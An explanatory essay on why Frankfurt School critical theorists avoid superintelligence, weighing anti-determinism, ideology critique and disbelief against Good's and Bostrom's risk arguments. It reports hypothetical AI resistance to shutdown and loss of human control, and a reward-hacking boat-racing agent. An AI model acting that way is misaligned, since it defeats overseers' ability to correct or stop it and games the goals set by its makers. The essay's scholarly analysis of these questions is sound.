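# Why critical theory avoids superintelligence: anti-determinism and distrust of futurology

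## What are critical theory and superintelligence?

Critical theory is a tradition of social criticism that began in Germany in the 1930s with a group of philosophers and social scientists known as the Frankfurt School. Critical theorists study how modern societies dominate people, often with their consent, and hope their work will help change those societies. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds people in nearly all cognitive work. Since the 1960s, a separate group of writers, including mathematicians, analytic philosophers and computer scientists, has argued that engineers could one day build such a system, and some of them think it could destroy humanity.

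Critical theorists have written little about superintelligence, and most of what they have written is about the people who predict it. Three of the tradition's commitments could explain this. Few people read both literatures, so this report begins with the vocabulary of each.

### The Frankfurt School

The Institute for Social Research opened in Frankfurt in 1923. Max Horkheimer, who became its director in 1930, wanted it to combine philosophy with psychology, political economy and the analysis of culture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023), the Frankfurt School is less a school than a loose tradition whose adherents keep arguing about how to define it. Its first members were unorthodox Marxists. Marx had expected workers to overthrow capitalism, but German workers in the 1930s had no revolutionary intent, and many turned to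 fascism. To explain this, Horkheimer's circle added Freud's psychology and Max Weber's sociology to Marx's economics. Horkheimer moved the Institute to Geneva before the Nazis closed it in Frankfurt, and in 1934 he re-established it at Columbia University in New York. After the war he, Theodor W. Adorno and the economist Friedrich Pollock brought it back to Frankfurt.

Horkheimer set out the programme of critical theory in a 1937 essay, "Traditional and Critical Theory", which appears in English in *Critical Theory* (Horkheimer, 1972). The essay begins with what most scientists mean by a theory, which is a set of linked propositions, some basic and the rest derived, that the scientist checks against the facts. Historians reason in the same way when they explain an event. Given circumstances a, b, c and d, they expect event q, but without d they expect r. Horkheimer accepted that this works,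 but objected that scholars treat it as the timeless nature of knowledge, when the problems they choose and the uses industry finds for their answers come out of a particular society. For example, hardly anyone mentioned Copernicus's astronomy in the sixteenth century, but it became a revolutionary force in the seventeenth. Horkheimer attributed this not only to the system's simplicity but also to the spread of mechanistic thinking. On his account, a critical theorist reflects on where her own theory comes from and also takes a side, aiming for the "abolition of social injustice".

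The best-known figures of the school's first generation are Horkheimer, Adorno, Herbert Marcuse and the essayist Walter Benjamin. Horkheimer and Adorno wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment* in American exile between 1939 and 1944. They argued that reason, which was supposed to free people from fear, had become the main instrument of their domination. Marcuse's *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) made a similar diagnosis of the affluent United States. Both books are critical of technology, but Delanty and Harris (2021), in *Critical theory and the question of technology*, warn against reading the first generation as nostalgic. Unlike conservative critics of the period, who disliked modernity as such, the Frankfurt writers objected to equating technical advance with progress, saw a close link between technology and capitalism, and did not want to return to a world without machines.

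Jürgen Habermas led the second generation of critical theorists. He worked with Horkheimer and Adorno in the 1950s, took over Horkheimer's chair in 1964, and later directed a Max Planck institute at Starnberg that studied living conditions in the "scientific-technical world". He came to think that his teachers' argument undermined itself, because if domination has corrupted every form of reason, it has also corrupted the reasoning critics use. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) he looked for a standard for criticism in ordinary conversation, where anyone who makes a claim owes the others reasons for it. Habermas died on 14 March 2026 at 96, according to NPR's *Acclaimed 20th century philosopher Jürgen Habermas dies at 96* (2026).

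Axel Honneth, who took the Frankfurt chair in 1996 and ran the Institute from 2001 to 2018, rebuilt the theory around recognition, the respect and care that people need from one another and will fight for when it is withheld. Seyla Benhabib, Nancy Fraser and Christoph Menke also belong to the third generation, and Benhabib and Fraser did much to bring feminism into the tradition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frankfurt School and Critical Theory* also places Andrew Feenberg in this generation. Feenberg, a student of Marcuse, was unusual among them in making technology a main subject. Later critical theorists include Rahel Jaeggi, Rainer Forst and Amy Allen.

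People also use "critical theory" more loosely, for feminist, critical race and postcolonial theory, or for the work of French thinkers such as Michel Foucault. This report uses the term narrowly, for the line from Horkheimer to Habermas and his successors. Critical AI scholarship is a separate and wider body of academic work, in which scholars ask who builds AI systems, who profits from them and whom they harm. Many of these scholars work in science and technology studies, the field that examines how laboratories, firms and users shape science and technology. They share several concepts and some commitments with the Frankfurt School, and Feenberg has worked to connect the two. But scholars can write excellent criticism of AI without having read Adorno, so their views on superintelligence are only indirect evidence of what critical theorists think.

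### Instrumental reason, reification and ideology critique

Instrumental reason means taking a goal as given and looking for the most efficient way to reach it. The idea comes from Weber, who saw modern bureaucracies extend means-end calculation into ever more of life, and Delanty and Harris call it the "master concept" through which the early Frankfurt School understood domination. For example, call-centre managers who judge staff by average call length will find many ways to shorten calls, but may go a long time without asking whether callers get their problems solved. Nobody in the tradition thinks people could do without this kind of reasoning. Habermas thought it appropriate for running an economy or a state administration, but objected when it took over areas of life that depend on people coming to an understanding with each other, such as raising children or political debate.

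Reification literally means turning into a thing. The Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács gave the term its classic treatment in 1923, when he combined Marx's analysis of commodities with Weber's analysis of bureaucracy. He argued that people who live in a society where nearly everything is for sale come to see their dealings with one another, and even their own abilities, as objects with a price. Later critical theorists adapted the word to their own theories. Honneth describes reification as a kind of forgetting, in which people lose sight of the recognition they owe each other. In the broad sense that matters most for AI, reification means mistaking a product of human relations for a thing with a life of its own. A tenant hears that "the market" has put up her rent, as though it were a change in the weather, when a landlord raised it under laws that a parliament passed, in a city whose council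 had decided how much housing to allow. In work published in 1947, Horkheimer and Adorno applied the idea to thought itself. They believed people had reduced thought to an automatic process, so that, in the translation quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "it can finally be replaced by the machine".

Critical theorists define ideology as a set of beliefs that hides relations of power and so helps to keep them in place. Ideology critique shows that a belief does this, and how. People who hold an ideological belief usually hold it sincerely, and their position in society makes it seem obvious, so critiquing it differs from exposing a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the phrase "illegal alien" as an example. It makes the lack of a permit sound like a trait of the person, and someone who has grown up with the phrase may never think to ask who wrote the permit rules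 or who gains from a workforce that cannot complain to the police. Showing that a belief is unpleasant or convenient is not enough to prove it ideological, and critical theorists have worked out tests of a belief's truth, social function and origin to tell when the label is fair.

### Superintelligence and the argument that it is dangerous

The argument for superintelligence starts with Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked as a statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design a better one still, and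 human intelligence would fall far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion". According to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, it is the origin of what later writers named the singularity. Good opened the paper, which was not mainly a warning, by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

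That proviso became the main subject of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide public. The book's two central claims had already appeared in a shorter paper, *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). One of them, the orthogonality thesis, is that an agent could in principle combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. According to the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a final goal is one to which an agent tailors everything else it does, rather than one it pursues only as a step towards something else. So a machine could be far more intelligent than any human and care only about calculating the decimals of pi, or counting the grains of sand on one particular island.

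The thesis concerns what is possible. Bostrom does not claim that all combinations of intelligence and goals are equally likely, or that engineers would find it easy to give a machine the goal they wanted. He also allows for odd cases, such as a mind that urgently wished to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also depends on his definition of "intelligence" as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which is very nearly what Horkheimer and Adorno meant by instrumental reason. They used the concept to describe a whole society and its history, while Bostrom uses it to describe a single agent. He leaves open whether a fully rational being would also have to see what is morally right, but argues that a system could be extremely powerful without seeing it.

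Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, because some things are useful for almost any purpose. Bostrom lists five: staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources. A machine that calculates pi will compute fewer digits if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it doesn't value its own existence. Bostrom argues that this doesn't require a psychological drive, just as people have no inner drive to file tax returns, yet most do because the consequences of not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

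He adds that an agent with strong rivals, or without efficient ways to use raw materials, may find that gathering more resources is not worth the effort. An observer who knows what means an agent will seek still cannot predict the particular steps it will take. Together, the two theses imply that an AI could endanger humanity without hating it. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the danger as indifference: people need scarce resources to live, and AI systems may have other uses for those resources.

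Agentic AI, a more recent and more practical term, refers to AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools, with little human direction. A programmer might give such a system a bug report and leave it to read the code, change it and rerun the tests until they pass, whereas an ordinary chatbot would only suggest a fix. Agentic systems exist, unlike superintelligence, and the two should not be confused. An agent can be quite limited and still do things that nobody told it to do. But Bostrom's theses are about agents, so the way present-day agentic systems behave is relevant to them.

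### The three commitments

Three commitments might keep critical theorists away from superintelligence. They reject technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and dictates how society changes. They suspect that speculative accounts of the future are ideology and serve the people who put them forward. They also believe in social shaping, the view that interests, institutions and conflicts determine which technologies people build and in what form.

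Not every strand of the tradition holds all three commitments. Delanty and Harris find in the first generation the view that technology has dynamics of its own and does not simply reduce to capitalism, which a determinist could partly accept. Marcuse insisted that no machine stands outside its social setting, but he was willing to speculate about the future. He hoped for a humanised technology and a different kind of society, and in 1968 Habermas criticised his hope for a "New Science" as utopian. Habermas attacked the idea that technical progress should settle political questions, yet he regarded technology as more or less neutral so long as people confined it to the control of nature. Delanty and Harris think this a serious mistake because it leaves technology outside social life altogether. If they read him correctly, Habermas, the most influential critical theorist of the past half-century,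 held at most a weak form of the third commitment.

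## How far does critical theory avoid superintelligence?

Nobody seems to have counted how often critical theorists discuss superintelligence, so the claim that they avoid it rests on reading particular works. Some critics write at length about AI without mentioning superintelligence. Others mention it only as a claim that other people make, and ask who benefits from making it. A few say openly that whether it will arrive is the wrong thing to discuss. Silence is weaker evidence of deliberate avoidance than an open refusal, because a silent writer may just be working on another subject.

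Critical theorists' silence on superintelligence is odd, because the machine Bostrom describes comes close to pure instrumental reason, which is one of their oldest subjects.

### Silence, commentary and refusal

*Synthetic media and computational capitalism* (Berry, 2025) proposes a critical theory of AI and never mentions superintelligence. It examines what happens to a culture once machines generate much of it. Berry borrows the word "inversion" from YouTube engineers, who found in 2013 that bots were sending the site as much traffic as people were, and feared that their fraud detector would flip and start treating human visitors as fake. He expects something similar across culture, with people assuming that a song or an essay came from a machine unless someone proves otherwise. In one of his examples, people write software that composes endless background music, then set up fake listeners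 to stream it and collect the payments. He cites an estimate that such artificial listening made up as much as 10% of all streams in 2021.

Berry thinks AI may change consciousness itself, until people can't tell their own thinking from what machines have fed them, a condition he calls "post-consciousness". He ends with ways to resist, such as federated social networks and coordinated strikes against exploitative platforms. But in his examples somebody is always using the system, usually to make money. He doesn't consider a system that pursues a goal against its builders' wishes, and he says nothing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at nearly all cognitive work and that many writers see as the step before superintelligence.

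Critics who treat superintelligent systems only as something other people talk about are easier to find, mostly in the wider body of critical AI scholarship. According to the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, AI companies have made AGI's promised effects on society central to their pitch to investors. It mentions a start-up that investors valued at $30 billion within about a year of its founder leaving OpenAI. In Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan makes the broader charge that stories about superintelligence draw attention away from the control that existing systems already exert.

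Portella (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of AGI?*, treats AGI as the dream of a ruling class that has lost touch with the society it rules. Portella draws on the philosopher Gilbert Simondon and on Marxist writers rather than on Adorno, but the method is recognisably ideology critique. The essay traces executives' hopes for AGI to religion and popular films, and mocks institutions that take millions to worry about runaway AI. Portella complains that films have taught people to fear machines that become conscious, when the likelier disaster is that a technocratic society hands control to mediocre systems that never do. This is nearer to Bostrom's argument than Portella seems to notice, since Bostrom's pi-calculating machine also needs no consciousness, only a goal and the skill to pursue it. Portella doesn't take the idea further because Portella doesn't believe that current models can reason.

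Open refusal to discuss the forecast is rarer, and the examples are partial. O'Sullivan comes closest, in a passage that appears in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, where the fundamental question is who benefits from the belief that AGI is coming, rather than whether it is coming. But O'Sullivan also begins to discuss the forecast by arguing that it would be reckless to stake public money on one speculative path, because nobody understands what kind of systems engineers are building. In *The Critics are Right*, Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, a Californian campaign group, sets the question aside for practical reasons. Bracy tells fellow progressives that whether AGI is close doesn't matter politically, because AI is already changing society.

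None of these critics belongs to the tradition that runs from Horkheimer to Habermas and his successors, and no leading figure in that tradition seems to have refused in print to discuss superintelligence. They avoid the topic by not writing about it, and so does Berry, who draws heavily on their tradition.

### A tradition that stopped writing about technology

One explanation for the silence on superintelligence is that critical theorists after the first generation largely stopped writing about technology of any kind, as Delanty and Harris find. Habermas gave technology no place in his major works. The main exception is his 1968 essay on science and technology, though Delanty and Harris add in a note that he later discussed genetics. They also criticize Honneth, whose theory of recognition leaves out the devices through which people now seek much of their recognition. They find technology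 missing from recent critical theorists' political philosophy and from postcolonial criticism too.

Delanty and Harris name two exceptions. One is the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa, who includes technology in his account of how modern life keeps speeding up, though he doesn't aim to develop a theory of technology. The other is Feenberg, who has written almost entirely about technology. Delanty and Harris also discuss several writers outside the core of the tradition who apply its ideas to digital technology, including Berry in an earlier book, so their verdict applies only to the leading theorists.

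Their own article, published in March 2021, unintentionally supports the point. They call for a new critical theory of technology and illustrate it with Facebook, Uber, WhatsApp, Tinder and Netflix, but their programme doesn't include AI.

Critical theory's neglect of technology explains much of its silence on superintelligence. A theorist who has nothing to say about the telephone will probably have nothing to say about superintelligence, so Honneth's silence need not imply an objection to Bostrom. Neglect explains much less about theorists who specialise in technology. If it were the whole cause, a critical theorist who wrote about AI should eventually have discussed superintelligence, but Berry wrote about AI and did not.

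Delanty and Harris argue that critical theory dropped technology as a subject largely because Habermas saw it as neutral and outside social life. If they are right, one cause of the silence is a view close to the opposite of the belief that society shapes technology.

### Disbelief and the "autocomplete" view

Critics may also avoid superintelligence because they don't believe AI systems are capable of much. This belief has a technical basis. Engineers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous quantity of text. When somebody uses the model, it computes which tokens are likely to come next, adds one to the text and repeats. On the "autocomplete" view, the model does nothing more, and readers only imagine that it thinks.

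In February 2026, Dan Kagan-Kans attacked this view in *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer. He collected similar statements from The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and N+1, and from the novelist Cory Doctorow, who calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". He traced them to the linguist Emily Bender, whose 2021 paper with Timnit Gebru and two others introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots". Other researchers have cited the paper about 8,000 times.

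Bender's argument is stronger than the slogans. She holds that a model trained only on the form of language cannot, in principle, learn meaning, because meaning connects words to things in the world and the model has only words. If this is true in principle, no improvement in the models could count against it. Kagan-Kans therefore calls it a philosophical definition that magazine writers have mistaken for a finding about what the systems can do.

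He himself argues that prediction is not simple at scale, because a model that predicts well across millions of different situations probably has to build some representation of the world. He adds that engineers now train models further, on which responses people prefer and on working through problems step by step. *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, published in The Argument, similarly objects that next-token prediction is one stage of training and produces models very different from the ones people now use. These points don't settle whether a model understands anything, but they do show that nobody can determine a system's limits from a description of its first stage of training.

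Kagan-Kans also gives sympathetic reasons for the disbelief. The technology industry had spent the previous decade promoting cryptocurrency. AI executives warn that their product might destroy the world but keep building it, so outsiders suspect that they don't mean the warning. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told him that researchers who expect rapid progress have tended to leave for industry, where the computing power is, so people who listen mainly to academics hear mainly from sceptics. Peer review is also slow, so a paper may describe models a generation or two behind the newest ones. This delay can explain outdated claims about chatbots, but it hardly explains the silence about an argument that Good published in 1965.

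The replies to Kagan-Kans were sharp, and they don't all answer the same charge. Brian Merchant (2026), in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, argued that left-wing critics were shaping public opinion. He cited polls in which Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, local campaigns against data centres, state laws, and the popularity of the 2023 strikes by actors and screenwriters. He also suspected that people who accuse the left of ignorance want to change the terms of the debate, and noted that the article had appeared in what he called an effective altruist newsletter. (Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that has strongly influenced research into AI risk.) These points concern whether the left is winning an argument about jobs, energy and copyright, which it could do while being wrong about where the technology is going.

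Gita Jackson defended the autocomplete view in Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, replying that doing the same mathematics billions of times doesn't make it into anything more. As a test, Jackson offered counting the letter r in "strawberry", which chatbots often got wrong. The test is weak because a model takes in text as tokens that can span several letters, which makes spelling awkward for it, and a system may miscount letters and still write a working program. Bracy sided mostly with Kagan-Kans, and said that anyone who works on AI policy on the left has to admit how widespread the dismissive view is. The historian Rutger Bregman went further in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, comparing liberals and academics who dismiss the threat of AI to conservatives who denied climate change.

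By 2026 the critics were describing systems that do much more than finish sentences. Merchant told a Carnegie Endowment interviewer that he wouldn't call AI useless and that few dispute that it can write code. Portella grants that models can produce convincing text and video and organise vast amounts of data with impressive, if imperfect, precision. Programmers also hand whole tasks to agentic systems. In autumn 2025 N+1 predicted that progress, which it thought was already slowing with GPT-5, would stall. As Kagan-Kans notes, companies released three markedly better models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5, within weeks. The following June, Portella was still citing GPT-5 as proof of a slowdown.

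Disbelief is widespread, and some of it was out of date when it appeared, but it doesn't fully explain why critics avoid superintelligence. Good and Bostrom made their arguments before there were capable chatbots, and their claim was about what engineers might one day build. A critic can think that ChatGPT is a parrot and still ask what would follow if a later system were not. Bender's argument also concerns meaning, while Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction and planning. To use Bender's argument against Bostrom's, a critic has to add that no system could plan well without understanding what it is doing. That is an empirical claim, and agentic systems make it harder to defend.

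Kagan-Kans's evidence is also limited because he chose his quotations to make a case, and his targets are American magazines, social media users and a linguist rather than Frankfurt School theorists. He allows for exceptions such as Senator Bernie Sanders. An earlier writer made the same complaint in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk*, while promoting his own article as an exception.

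The political theorist Jodi Dean, in *Speaking to capital*, instead attributes what she calls "the missing left" to the left's weakness. Union membership in the American private sector is around 6%, and neither main party represents the working class, so in her view only environmental campaigners are in a position to do much about AI. She adds that the heads of AI companies already warn of mass unemployment, surveillance and even extinction, so outside critics, who have less expertise, have nothing new to say. Her first point applies better to parties and unions than to professors, who can write articles even when unions are weak. Her second is more useful because it suggests why critics who discuss extinction so often discuss the executives who talk about it.

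### Two research communities that seldom work together

The nearest thing to a measurement is a computer science study, Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). It compares researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep powerful systems under control, with researchers in AI ethics, who study bias, accountability and other present harms. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 keywords typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research. After a language model checked the matches, they kept 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. They classed an author as pure safety or pure ethics if all the keywords in the author's papers came from one list, and as mixed otherwise. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

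In this network, 83.1% of the links joined authors in the same group. Roytburg and Miller also tried to connect safety authors to ethics authors through chains of co-authors. Within five steps they could connect 16.9% of such pairs, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were assigned at random. They conclude that the two fields are deeply insular, and connect the split partly to the "distraction argument", the complaint that worry about unlikely catastrophes takes money and attention from people whom AI already harms.

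Some of Roytburg and Miller's other figures are less striking than they look. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two groups, which they take to mean that a small elite connects the fields. But the share was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels, so most of the concentration would exist without any divide between safety and ethics. Just over half of the authors in the network (2,328) are mixed, so although there is a gap, many people fall between the two groups.

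The study bears on critical theory only indirectly. Co-authorship shows who works together, not who reads whom, and philosophers and sociologists do not usually publish in conference proceedings. Roytburg and Miller list critical theory among the roots of AI ethics, but the work they cite for this is an article about Foucault, who is outside the tradition as this report defines it. Their numbers make it plausible that critics who learn about AI from colleagues in ethics seldom meet anyone who takes superintelligence seriously, and so may never have to decide what they think of it.

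### What is left for the three commitments to explain

Habermas, Honneth and most of their successors seldom wrote about technology, which explains nearly all of their neglect of superintelligence. The magazine writers whom Kagan-Kans quotes avoid the subject mostly because they don't believe in superintelligence, and perhaps partly because of their peers' influence.

Berry is harder to explain in these ways. He specialises in technology, and he doesn't think AI is weak, since he expects it to produce work that people can't distinguish from their own and to change how they think. But he does hold versions of the commitments. He says that his history of AI is not technological determinism. He uses the term "computational ideology" for the habit of seeing computation as an independent force rather than something people built. He also objects when engineers say that networks "learn" or that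 models "understand", because such words hide the workers and machinery behind the system. A theorist with these views will tend to treat a description of a machine with its own purposes as another case of reification, and to want to correct the description before asking whether the machine is dangerous.

This is an inference from what Berry says about smaller claims, and he may have left out superintelligence only because he was writing about something else. The inference is safer for O'Sullivan, who discusses superintelligence directly and gives its political function as the reason for distrust. Bracy's case also suggests that a critic can think AI important without taking up superintelligence, since she urges the left to take AI seriously but sets AGI aside. These are only a few texts, and two of the three writers work outside the Frankfurt tradition. In such cases, anti-determinism and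 distrust of futurology could help explain why people who know about AI and think it powerful study the prediction of superintelligence as a social fact without asking whether it is true. Neglect and disbelief don't explain this.

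## Does the case for superintelligence risk rest on technological determinism?

A critic who thinks AI is powerful may still have a principled reason to ignore predictions of superintelligence. The predictions seem to assume that technology develops by itself, which most historians of technology deny. If the predictions depend on that assumption, a critical theorist can reject them without studying the details. But people use "technological determinism" for at least three different beliefs.

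### Three beliefs under one name

The political scientist Bruce Bimber separated them in a chapter of *Does Technology Drive History?*, a 1994 collection edited by Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx.

According to nomological determinism, technology develops in an order fixed by the laws of nature, and each step forces particular changes on society. On this view, once people had steam engines, factory towns had to follow, whatever anyone believed or voted for.

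On the normative account, people come to judge every decision by efficiency and output, and stop arguing about which goals are worth having, without anything forcing them to. A hospital board that compares all proposals by patients treated per hour may end up with a building, a rota and a booking system that none of its members would have chosen if they had discussed what the hospital was for.

On the unintended-consequences account, inventions have effects that their makers did not plan or foresee. For example, the engineers who made cars cheap did not intend to create commuter suburbs.

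Bimber thought that only the nomological account should be called technological determinism. The normative account is about what people value, so it isn't really about technology, and the unintended consequences account leaves the future open, so it isn't deterministic. Few historians defend the nomological account. According to MIT Press's description of the collection (1994), historians who look closely at where technologies come from generally find that these technologies are social products, which democracies can control.

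### Habermas on progress that only seems autonomous

Critical theory's best-known text on technological determinism is Habermas's *Technik und Wissenschaft als "Ideologie"?* (1968), an essay written for Marcuse's seventieth birthday. In it, Habermas attacked the technocracy thesis, the claim that technical progress sets requirements that politics must meet. He had in mind conservative West German thinkers such as Helmut Schelsky and Arnold Gehlen.

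Habermas starts with how governments justify themselves. Defenders of nineteenth-century capitalism could say that the market was a fair exchange between free people and that the state only enforced the rules. Once governments began managing the economy to prevent crises, this stopped being convincing, so they promised growth, job security and welfare instead. Such a government spends its time on what Habermas called technical questions, about how to reach a given goal, and has little use for what he called practical questions, about the norms people should live by. In a lecture given the same year, *Some Conditions for Revolutionizing Late Capitalist Societies*, Habermas (1968) explained why such a government prefers voters who stay out of politics. Technical tasks don't require public discussion, and discussing them might lead the public to question the system that produced those tasks.

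From the late nineteenth century, large-scale industrial research joined science, technology and commerce into one system, and states added military research. Habermas accepted that economic growth had come to depend on this research. But the dependence makes progress look like an independent variable with its own laws, which politicians can only obey. He called progress "quasi-autonomous" and insisted that social interests still determine its direction, uses and speed. Its apparent independence helps to justify a system in which citizens choose between rival teams of leaders and leave the practical questions alone.

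A minister who says the country must put AI into its welfare offices because other countries will do so is using the technocracy thesis. Members of parliament may then argue about suppliers and budgets but never about whether a machine should judge a claim for sickness benefit. In Bimber's terms, the minister's story is nomological and false, but people who believe it behave as the normative account describes. *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) opens with a similar point from the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, that even if technology doesn't drive history, it matters a good deal that influential people believe it does.

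Habermas gives critics a good reason to be suspicious when someone says that a technology is coming whether people like it or not. His essay is less useful to a critic who wants to say that technology has no direction of its own. He found compelling Gehlen's idea that people have handed over the functions of their own bodies to machines in sequence, first the work of hands and legs, then the production of energy, then the senses, and finally the controlling functions of the brain. Habermas concluded that technical development follows the logic of work itself, and that people could not swap their technology for a fundamentally different kind as long as they have to live by labour. He therefore accepted something close to the nomological account's claim about the order in which technology develops, but rejected its claim that society has to obey. Good's argument about ultraintelligent machines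 starts from the last step in the sequence Habermas accepted, machines that do the work of brains.

### Marcuse and the charge of determinism

Habermas was also arguing with Marcuse, who thought technology was inherently political. In a passage Habermas quotes, Marcuse says that technology is domination even before anyone decides how to use it, because ruling interests shape how machines are built. On this view, a factory designer builds the owner's wish for control into the assembly line, and workers who took over the factory would inherit a line designed to control them. Feenberg later developed this idea into a theory of design. In *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse called the result technological rationality. People submit to the technical apparatus because it makes life more comfortable, and their submission seems reasonable to them rather than political.

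If domination is built into science and technology themselves, people can free themselves only by inventing a new science and technology. Habermas rejected Marcuse's "New Science" because he didn't think anyone could say what it would be. He also noticed that Marcuse wavered, because elsewhere in the same book Marcuse says that a computer can serve a capitalist or a socialist government equally well, which implies that the technology itself is neutral.

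Several of the tradition's own members suspected the first generation of determinism. The sociologist Claus Offe asked in the title of a 1968 essay whether *One-Dimensional Man* was a version of the technocracy thesis. In *The Critique of Power* (1985), Honneth makes a related complaint about *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, that Horkheimer and Adorno modelled the domination of people on the domination of nature and so left little room for social groups to resist or change the outcome. The two criticised books do read at times as though a single logic controlled everything. But Marcuse says in the introduction to *One-Dimensional Man* that he will waver between two hypotheses, that advanced industrial society can prevent real change for the foreseeable future and that there are forces that could break it open. In both books the trouble starts with a kind of reasoning and a kind of society, so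 neither is nomological in Bimber's sense. They are closer to the normative account, in which people have lost the habit of asking what their efficiency is for.

### The risk argument, premise by premise

The argument for superintelligence risk has no official version. The one below combines the arguments of Good and Bostrom with the view, common among people worried about the risk, that competition drives AI development.

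1. Engineers could in principle build an AI system that far exceeds people in nearly all cognitive work.
2. Present incentives will lead some company or state to build one, unless somebody prevents it.
3. With methods like today's, the makers may well give it goals they did not intend.
4. People would find it very hard to stop a superintelligent system with unintended goals.
5. So unless somebody prevents its construction, or finds a reliable way to set its goals, there is a serious risk that people will lose control of their future.

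Premise 1 is a claim about what is physically possible and involves no view of history. People could see from birds that something heavier than air could fly, but not whether or when anyone would build aeroplanes. A critic can reject premise 1 by arguing that machines cannot understand anything, or that "intelligence" isn't a single ability that can grow far past the human level. Neither argument is an objection to determinism.

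Premise 3, about unintended goals, requires only the unintended-consequences account. Engineers usually train a system by rewarding it for something they can measure, which may not be quite what they want. In 2016 OpenAI researchers described rewarding an agent for points in a boat-racing game. It found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared, and it scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. Critics of AI describe similar failures in more serious cases. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a recruiting program that had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's".

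Critical theorists ought to find premise 3 the easiest to accept, because it resembles their complaint about instrumental reason. A call centre that shortens calls without solving problems has the same fault as the boat. The premise adds that engineers can build a machine with this fault, which then pursues the wrong goal with great skill.

Premise 4 is a claim about what one kind of machine could do. It looks the most deterministic of the premises because, in the situation it describes, a technology would dictate what happens to society. Bostrom's reasons for it, such as the claim that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off, may be mistaken, but they don't imply that technology drove history before such a machine existed. A critic who says that society has always shaped technology is describing the past, while premise 4 concerns a machine that, unlike earlier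 ones, could escape human control. To reject the premise, the critic has to show that people would keep control of such a machine, for instance because it could never act outside the institutions that run it. A later section covers whether the record of present-day AI agents, including the incidents of 2026, supports that view.

That leaves premise 2, where most accusations of determinism land.

### Would somebody build it anyway?

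Bostrom comes closest to nomological determinism with the technological completion conjecture in *Superintelligence*. Unless people effectively stop doing science and technology, he says, they will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could give them. If the conjecture is true, and superintelligence is possible and counts as such a capability, only a general collapse or halt of research would keep people from building it.

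This looks like determinism about the destination, though not about the route or the date. Bostrom uses it to argue for a choice about order. If people will eventually obtain all these capabilities, the order in which they obtain them matters, so he recommends delaying dangerous technologies and hurrying protective ones. For example, it would make sense to develop reliable methods for setting an AI's goals before building a very capable AI. In an earlier paper he also allowed that the conjecture could be false, because some capability might be too difficult ever to reach, or people might never develop it.

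Hardly any evidence could count against the conjecture. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and nobody is known to have cloned a human being since, but a believer in the conjecture can reply that it has only been thirty years. The conjecture therefore deserves little weight in an argument about the next few decades, and critics of determinism are right to distrust it. However, premise 2 does not depend on the conjecture. It is a conditional forecast of what will happen if the handful of companies and governments already trying to build superintelligence continue their present conduct.

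Premise 2 does need some explanation of why these companies and governments won't stop. The most careful one comes from Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who published *On Technological Determinism* in 2015. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that interviewed him in 2025, he founded the Centre for the Governance of AI and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. His critics may hold it against him that he studied determinism as an academic and then went to work for one of the companies in the race.

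Dafoe thinks sociologists and determinists often look at different scales. Someone who studies one laboratory over five years will find quarrels, accidents and choices that could have gone otherwise, while someone who studies all the world's states over three centuries will find that nearly all ended up with railways, electricity and rifles. He explains this by competition. If one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, its neighbours have to adopt the technology too or lose resources to that group. Over time, the societies that remain are mostly ones that adopted it. He calls this military-economic adaptationism.

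Japan's history fits this well. From the 1630s its rulers kept most foreigners out, and for two centuries they could decide which foreign techniques to allow. That freedom shrank quickly after American warships arrived in 1853 to demand trade, and within a generation Japan had railways, a conscript army and a modern navy. The pressure to adopt them came from other states, not from a change in the technology.

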